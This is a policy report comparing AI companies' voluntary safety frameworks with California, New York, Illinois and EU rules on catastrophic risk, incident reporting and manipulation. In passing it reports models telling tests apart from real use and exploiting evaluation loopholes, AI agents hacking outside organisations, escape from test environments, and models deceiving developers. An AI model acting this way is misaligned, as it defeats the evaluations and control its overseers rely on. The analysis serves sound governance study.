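# Legal obligations and voluntary company safety frameworks for AI developers

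## Company safety frameworks and the laws that apply beside them

Companies that develop the most capable AI models work under safety frameworks they write themselves and under the law. A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which severe risks it tracks, which thresholds prompt it to act, and what it then does. The law includes a handful of recent statutes for AI developers, in the European Union and in American states, and the much older criminal, civil and consumer law that applies to every business.

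Company safety frameworks and the law cover overlapping but different sets of harms. Most frameworks concentrate on rare catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. The law also covers smaller harms and other kinds of harm, including a single death or a breach of one person's rights. A company's framework may therefore give it no reason to act on a harm that the law treats as serious.

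### How a safety framework works

METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

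A company begins a framework by describing a threat model, a plausible path from something an AI model can do to a severe harm. In a biological weapons threat model, for example, the AI model might give detailed advice to a person with basic scientific training, who then uses it to release a known pathogen. METR found that the most common threat models across the twelve documents were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

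The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has a similar pair, with the lower threshold covering significant help to people with an undergraduate-level technical background and the higher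 one covering substantial help to state weapons programs.

The company then tests whether the model has crossed the threshold. The tests need to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, because a careless test will understate what a determined user could get from the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate the acquisition of a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Results can fall close to the threshold, as when OpenAI judged that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

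If the model has crossed the threshold, or is close to it, the company adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, from theft. Others limit what users can obtain from the model after release. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High threshold, and during development for one that reaches its Critical threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. As a last resort, nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

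The sequence depends on reliable testing, which has become harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected before release, and a framework that depends on detection would then require no action.

The documents also vary. Only nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds; METR found none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions because it considers the science of risk assessment too young for fixed numbers. Each company also decides for itself which dangers to list, and the lists differ. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind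 adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

### Four laws for AI developers

Legislators adopted much of this structure. In the findings of SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and more demanding California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. That bill would have required developers to be able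 to shut a model down completely. The state laws that passed stay much closer to what companies were already doing.

**The EU AI Act** has the widest reach. It places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the heavier duties in practice bind any company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, grants a waiver. The EU can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk.

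These duties began on August 2, 2025. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they can show that they do so by signing and following the EU Code of Practice, which details the steps. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories to the Code's safety chapter, but Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal obligations, and Kodama and Chen explain that the Commission expects it to show how it meets them, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

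The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. The AI Office can demand documents, examine models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

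The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve, but it soon used those powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reported on the Commission's questioning of both companies.

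**The three state laws**, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, share one template. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

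A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. It must also comply with that framework. This is the main legal change from the voluntary period, since a company that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty. Some companies have responded with a separate compliance framework, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework or OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, alongside their older safety framework.

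The required framework covers catastrophic risk. All three laws define this, in short, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. But the legislatures set no capability thresholds. SB 53 requires a description of the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company still decides how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards apply.

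The penalties section of the California law covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements. The law's duties apply only to frontier models, so it encourages but does not require large developers to report incidents involving models they trained with less computing power.

The three laws differ mainly in their dates, agencies and penalty amounts. In each state, the attorney general sues to recover the penalty.

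| Law | Duties start | Who receives reports | Maximum civil penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | New York State Senate |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Illinois General Assembly |

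New York's RAISE Act changed after it was first signed. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That version, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one very similar to the California law.

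Some descriptions of New York's law are outdated. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold of 100 people and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but the current text has a threshold of more than 50 people and no cost test. The law still differs from California's in that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and the supervising office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

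Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the only one of the three laws that requires a yearly audit by an outside party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models across the country. That standard could be short-lived, because a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

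European penalties can be far larger than American ones. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, a fine of 3 percent would be €1.5 billion. In California, the same company would face at most $1 million per violation, though fines for several violations could add up. CSIS found that governments largely agree on how to regulate frontier developers, through published frameworks, risk assessment and mitigation, but disagree on which models, which risks and how large a harm the rules should cover. The EU rules go further than any of the state laws on all three.

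### General law

None of these statutes replaces the law that applies to everyone. All three state laws contain nearly the same clause, which provides that their duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing rights or remedies. Criminal law, negligence, product liability and consumer protection law therefore still apply to AI developers, and these statutes do not exempt a developer from them even if it follows its safety framework fully.

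For people who suffer harm, general law matters more than the new statutes. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations of their acts, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. An injured person who wants compensation has to bring a claim under general law. That person must prove, among other things, that the company's conduct caused the injury, but the claim does not depend on 50 casualties or on how much computing power went into the model.

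### Two distinctions

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, so a company can find that a model has crossed one before anyone has been harmed. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

An incident definition covers events that have already happened. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice have ten days to report a serious incident that leads to a death, regardless of the model's test scores. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a frontier model that injures one person is a critical safety incident, which developers must report. The reporting duty can therefore begin far below the 50 casualties in the state's definition of catastrophic risk. California's incident definition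 also depends partly on risk, because it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer and thereby reveals a greater risk of catastrophe, even if no one is hurt.

Whether a company's framework requires stronger safeguards is a separate question from whether the law requires it to report an incident. A company may be right that its model stayed below every capability threshold, and so needed no stronger safeguards, and still owe a regulator a report about what the model did. Conversely, a model far above a threshold may never be involved in an incident.

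The other distinction is why a harm falls outside a framework, which may be because of its kind, its size or how it came about.

The simplest case is a kind of harm that a framework doesn't cover. Suppose a company uses an AI model to sort job applications, and the model rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The company could break discrimination law thousands of times. Yet among the twelve frameworks that METR compared, only Cohere's and NVIDIA's list unlawful discrimination as a risk. The other ten don't provide for measuring that risk, so the number of victims would make no difference under them.

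SB 53's definition excludes some harms because of their *size*, even when they result from conduct it lists. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital network without human supervision and causes $50 million in losses has carried out a cyberattack, which the definition lists, but the loss is a twentieth of the $1 billion it requires. A company whose framework covers only what SB 53 demands would have no commitment that addresses a loss on this scale.

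How a model contributes to a harm can matter even when the harm's kind and size both qualify. For example, an attacker might kill sixty people with a chemical weapon after a model repeated instructions that were already on public websites. California and OpenAI both list chemical weapons, and sixty deaths exceed California's threshold of fifty. But SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type, and OpenAI's High threshold counts only help that goes beyond the tools of 2021. The attack could therefore fall outside both the statutory definition and the company's threshold. Prosecutors could still charge the attacker with murder, and the victims' families could still sue the developer, though they might not win.

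## How Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophe for themselves and for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a safety framework for their own purposes and a compliance framework for regulators. The two kinds of framework define catastrophe differently. OpenAI's safety framework is concerned with harm to thousands of people, while its compliance framework uses SB 53's figure of 50 people. Anthropic's safety framework gives no general figure.

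### How each company divides the work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. In a footnote to version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic says that "catastrophic risk" refers generally to the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and it addresses SB 53 and similar laws in separate compliance frameworks. The policy comes closest to specifying a scale of harm in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

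Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 shortly before SB 53 took effect, covers more kinds of attack than the policy does. In a July overview of its commitments, Anthropic (2026) lists cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which is also one of the EU's systemic risks. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields, but none for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons.

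*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, traces part of this gap to February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy removed radiological and nuclear risks. The new version also removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously assessed without making them a formal category. Anthropic did not explain the removal. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now consider these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, which would be consistent with the very large events described in its footnote.

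Anthropic's policy also covers dangers that SB 53 does not list. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that could do the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic worries that such rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Either could happen without a weapon, a crime or a single incident, so it could fall outside the California definition entirely.

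The second version of OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI writes that it chose a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address many smaller harms.

OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document is both OpenAI's required framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework that the EU Code of Practice calls for. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI warns that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the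 legal definitions, does not depend on the amount of computing power used in training. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" in both documents but sets very different thresholds for it. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is at least 40 times as high as the other document's for casualties and at least 200 times as high for money.

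OpenAI's two documents describe nearly the same levels of capability, although one sets a much lower bar for harm. In biology and chemistry, Tier 2 of the compliance framework repeats the High threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold. The cybersecurity tiers also follow the older thresholds closely. SB 53 allows this because it lets developers choose their own capability thresholds. The similarity also has a practical justification, since a novice who succeeds in making a biological weapon might kill fifty people or many thousands, and evaluators could hardly tell which by testing the model's laboratory advice.

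The documents differ more in the dangers they cover. In the Preparedness Framework, nuclear and radiological weapons are only a research topic, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. The compliance framework includes them among its main risks, although OpenAI concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats. The compliance framework also adds harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control, with tiers that describe a model's autonomy and ability to deceive. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

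### The definition in SB 53

A risk must meet every part of SB 53's definition to count as catastrophic, and several parts don't concern the number of victims. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm. Because the definition covers storage and use, a company can't ignore a model just because it hasn't released it. For example, thieves might steal the model's weights, or the model might cause damage while the company's own staff are using it.

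The casualty threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would exceed it. OpenAI mentions only deaths when it gives the figure in its compliance framework. The omission probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI also states there that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

A risk can qualify on the financial figure alone, without any casualties. The figure includes only damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible, and excludes a fall in the value of shares. If an attack destroyed $300 million worth of a company's equipment and its market value then fell by $5 billion, the relevant figure would be $300 million. The law does not specify whether lost sales count. OpenAI's "severe harm" is broader because it refers to economic damage in general.

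All the harm must also arise from a single incident, a term that SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws do not define. A simultaneous attack on fifty hospitals looks like one incident, but it is less clear whether fifty attacks over a month by copies of the same AI agent are one incident or several. A developer that wanted to keep a risk outside the definition would have reason to treat such attacks as separate incidents, while an attorney general would have reason to treat them as one.

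The incident must then involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

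The condition about human oversight excludes many risks. For example, if a criminal uses a model to plan and direct a cyberattack but approves each step, the attack has human supervision and the model is not evading anyone's control, so the risk would fall outside the definition even if hundreds of people could die. OpenAI's two documents don't have this gap, since both cover models that help people carry out cyberattacks. The weapons clause in SB 53 doesn't have it either, because it covers expert help to a human attacker.

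The definition also has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that is already public. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model, but has no equivalent for foreign governments or for state and local police. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

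SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader version of the definition. The figures and kinds of conduct are the same, but this version applies to any foundation model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The law therefore protects a safety employee at a frontier developer from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's published framework need not cover that model.

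New York and Illinois use the same definition as California. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois version as "virtually identical" to the other two, and all three texts have the same figures, conduct, exclusions and rule on share value. New York originally used a different term. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law kept the same general categories of conduct but now specifies harm from a single incident. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm.

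The figures in California's definition of catastrophic risk could be slow to change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the supervising offices may recommend changes to any part of the law in their annual reports, but those reports start only in 2028 and 2029.

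Other developers describe the risk mainly by what a model can do. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds are qualitative accounts of how a model could help with, or carry out, actions that lead to severe harm. Meta considers whether a model could "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios in its framework. It would not release a model that gives significant help toward a scenario, and it would stop development if a model reached the critical level. xAI's benchmark scores also measure a model's ability rather than the size of a harm.

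| Definition | People | Money | Other conditions or description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in SB 53 (California) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, excluding share value | Single incident; listed conduct; three exclusions | AGORA |
| Catastrophic risk in the RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | New York State Senate |
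| Catastrophic risk in SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Illinois General Assembly |
| Figures in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident; the document also adopts California's definition | OpenAI |
| Severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No single-incident condition | OpenAI |
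| Catastrophic risk in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No general figure | No general figure | Existential threats, global destabilization and similar harms | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds | Qualitative | Qualitative | Help with, or autonomous execution of, actions leading to severe harm | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta's risk thresholds | Based on threat scenarios | Based on threat scenarios | Whether the model uniquely enables a scenario | Future of Life Institute |

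### A cyberattack that kills 60 people

Suppose an AI agent running on a frontier model breaks into a power company's control systems without human supervision. The attack destroys $2 billion worth of equipment and causes a blackout that kills 60 people.

The attack exceeds both of SB 53's numerical thresholds, although exceeding one would be enough. It is a single incident, and the law's list of covered conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks. None of the exclusions seems to apply. If the developer could have foreseen a material risk of such an attack, that risk was catastrophic under the law, and the developer's compliance framework should have addressed it.

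The developer would also have to report the attack as a critical safety incident, because a catastrophic risk had materialized. California allows 15 days, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, so no "foreseeable" risk had materialized. It would still have to report the deaths if they resulted from a loss of control over the model. But if a user had deliberately sent the agent to attack the power company and then left it to run unsupervised, that might be hard to call a loss of control, and the duty to report would then depend on whether the risk was foreseeable.

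Under the Preparedness Framework, the same attack is too small to be a severe harm, because sixty deaths are far fewer than thousands and $2 billion is at most 1 percent of "hundreds of billions". The framework could still have required OpenAI to act before the attack. Its definition of harm determines which dangers OpenAI tracks, but the duty to add safeguards depends on the model's abilities. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a complete operation against reasonably well-defended targets. An agent that could shut down a power company by itself may well have that ability, in which case OpenAI would have needed strong safeguards before releasing the model.

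Anthropic's policy would be less relevant to this attack. A regional blackout neither poses an existential threat nor destabilizes global systems, and the policy has no cyber threshold. Its threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, which this attack probably would not do. The company's relevant commitments would be in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offense.

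### Sixty deaths in separate conversations

Suppose 60 people with no connection to one another die in different places over a year. Each had asked the same model for medical advice, and each time it recommended a lethal combination of medicines.

The number of deaths is the same as in the cyberattack, but SB 53 counts deaths per incident, not per year. If each conversation is an incident, the largest incident killed one person. Because the law does not define an incident, an attorney general could argue that the incident was a single faulty update that caused all 60 deaths. Even if a court agreed, the conduct would probably not be on the law's list. The model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and the listed crimes include murder and assault but not manslaughter, which is closer to a death caused by careless advice.

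Even if California lowered the figure of 50 to one, these deaths would probably still fall outside the definition unless the legislature also changed the list of conduct. The developer also would not have to report them as critical safety incidents, because nobody stole the model's weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and the model did not deceive the developer.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require a single incident, so in principle separate deaths from dangerous medical advice could add up. Sixty deaths would be too few, and although 6,000 would reach the casualty threshold, OpenAI still doesn't track this danger. The company tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria: a plausible path to severe harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, sufficient severity, an outcome that was not achievable with earlier tools, and harm that is immediate or impossible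 to remedy. Deaths spread over a year might not meet the last criterion, because OpenAI could correct the model after the first few.

Anthropic's policy would not cover the deaths either, whether there were 60 or 6,000. Neither company claims that its safety framework covers everything it considers important. For other concerns, Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. In the EU, one such death could count as a serious incident. The families could also sue under general law wherever the facts supported a claim.

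### Why the companies keep two documents

Anthropic's main explanation is that it wants to focus its policy on the most important measures against the risks it ranks highest, rather than "expand it to address every obligation we face". When it published the compliance framework, Anthropic added that the voluntary policy would reflect what it believes best practices should be, even where they go beyond or differ from current rules. OpenAI similarly says it wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to change with the company's practices.

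Under either explanation, a company could still accept the legal definition. In a June proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. It supports the figures as a legal standard but sets a much higher bar for the risks its own policy is meant to address.

OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that SB 53 requires it to follow, so it may face no penalty for breaking a stricter promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework.

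OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework makes at least one promise that is missing from the matching tiers of its compliance framework. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The compliance framework does say that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but withholding a model from customers is a weaker measure than halting its development. If a model reached a Critical threshold and OpenAI kept developing it without specifying those safeguards, OpenAI would break its voluntary promise but could argue that it had complied with the framework that counts in law.

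Earlier versions of Anthropic's voluntary policy implied that the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors. Williams and Freund were concerned that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but noted that the old commitment had always contained an escape clause.

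SB 53 would not have prevented this change even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework. A large developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both its new policy and its reasons. The law can penalize a company for breaking a promise in its framework but does not stop the company from removing that promise, so having two documents is a smaller loss than it first appears.

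Putting every promise in the enforceable document could also backfire. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. A legal penalty would strengthen that incentive and also give companies a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund conclude that openness about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. This is a reasonable argument for keeping ambitious goals in a voluntary document, but it is less persuasive for a firm commitment such as OpenAI's promise to halt development, which outsiders may rely on when they judge how safe the company is.

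SB 53 may also apply to the companies' voluntary documents. The law defines a frontier AI framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. An attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy meet that definition, whatever the companies call them. Anthropic could answer that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in another sense. But a biological attack on the scale of COVID-19 would kill far more than 50 people, so protocols against it would also address a catastrophic risk as California defines it. The companies' better argument is that the law requires "a" framework and that they have published one to comply. The text of SB 53 does not settle whether the voluntary documents are covered.

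SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, so the rule could apply to a voluntary document. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely promised to halt development and later changed its mind might have made no false statement when it published the promise. Its position would be weaker if it left the promise on its website after deciding not to halt.

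## Harmful manipulation under the EU Code of Practice

Suppose a political group uses an AI model to run thousands of fake accounts, which hold long, friendly conversations with voters before an election and gradually mislead them about a candidate. The operation might change the election result without killing anyone or destroying property. It would then fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and in the New York and Illinois laws, however many voters it reached. Under the EU Code of Practice, it would be harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory of the safety chapter must assess.

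OpenAI signed that chapter. Three months before the Code's publication in July 2025, it had removed persuasion from its own safety framework.

### Systemic risk and Article 55

The AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that build on the model.

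The definition sets no minimum number of victims or sum of money. A campaign that misled millions of voters could meet the second and third conditions through its effect on society. The first condition is harder to satisfy, because if a much older model could run the same campaign equally well, a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the most capable models. The Code largely rules out this argument for signatories by requiring them to always treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

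Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack.

Article 5 of the Act separately protects individuals by banning AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies to small models as well as large ones. But it concerns what a particular system does to people, whereas Article 55 requires a developer to assess a model for this danger before anyone has built such a system.

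### The Code's procedure

Article 55 does not specify how a provider should assess a systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that sets out the steps. Independent experts drafted this part for the Commission over nine months.

A signatory first lists the risks that could stem from its model. The Code suggests many, including discrimination, damage to democratic processes, non-consensual sexual images, and risks to public mental health. The signatory decides which of the listed risks are systemic, then must add these four whatever its analysis found: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation.

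The Code describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets may be large populations, such as voters, or a few people who make high-stakes decisions, such as finance ministers. The means include persuasion, deception and personalized targeting. The drafters were particularly concerned about long conversations and about influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

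For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios, gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. A qualitative estimate such as "moderate" is enough. The tests must draw out at least as much ability as a realistic attacker could. For manipulation, that would mean giving the model instructions a skilled propagandist would write, as well as testing its default behavior. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company searches for evaluators and finds none.

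The signatory must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept by defining tiers, which work much like the capability thresholds in a safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and describe what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. For manipulation, a company might set a tier at the point where a conversation with its model changes people's opinions twice as much as a typical campaign advertisement does. If tiers are unsuitable for a systemic risk that the company identified itself, it may use other criteria, but the Code does not allow this for the four named risks.

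The company then compares the model with its tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. The company may proceed if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or restrict the model, then repeat the assessment. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that this cycle continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The company must complete the full process at least once before putting the model on the market.

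The Code requires companies to justify their tiers but does not define any, so two companies could set very different tiers for the same danger. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to choose.

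Companies have studied biological risk for years, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Evaluations of manipulation are likely to differ more, because companies have tested for it for less time and there is less agreement about what to measure.

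Some safety frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a developer relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

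### What signing the Code proves

In EU product law, a presumption of conformity means that regulators treat a company as complying with a rule unless there is evidence that it does not. Article 55 grants this presumption to providers that follow a harmonized standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The presumption applies only to the obligations under the Act that the standard covers.

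Until a harmonized standard exists, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence. Even if a signatory followed every measure, the Commission could find that it had failed to deal with a serious risk from its model. Signing the Code without following its measures is even weaker evidence of compliance.

Signing the Code has practical benefits. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so they know what questions to expect. It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

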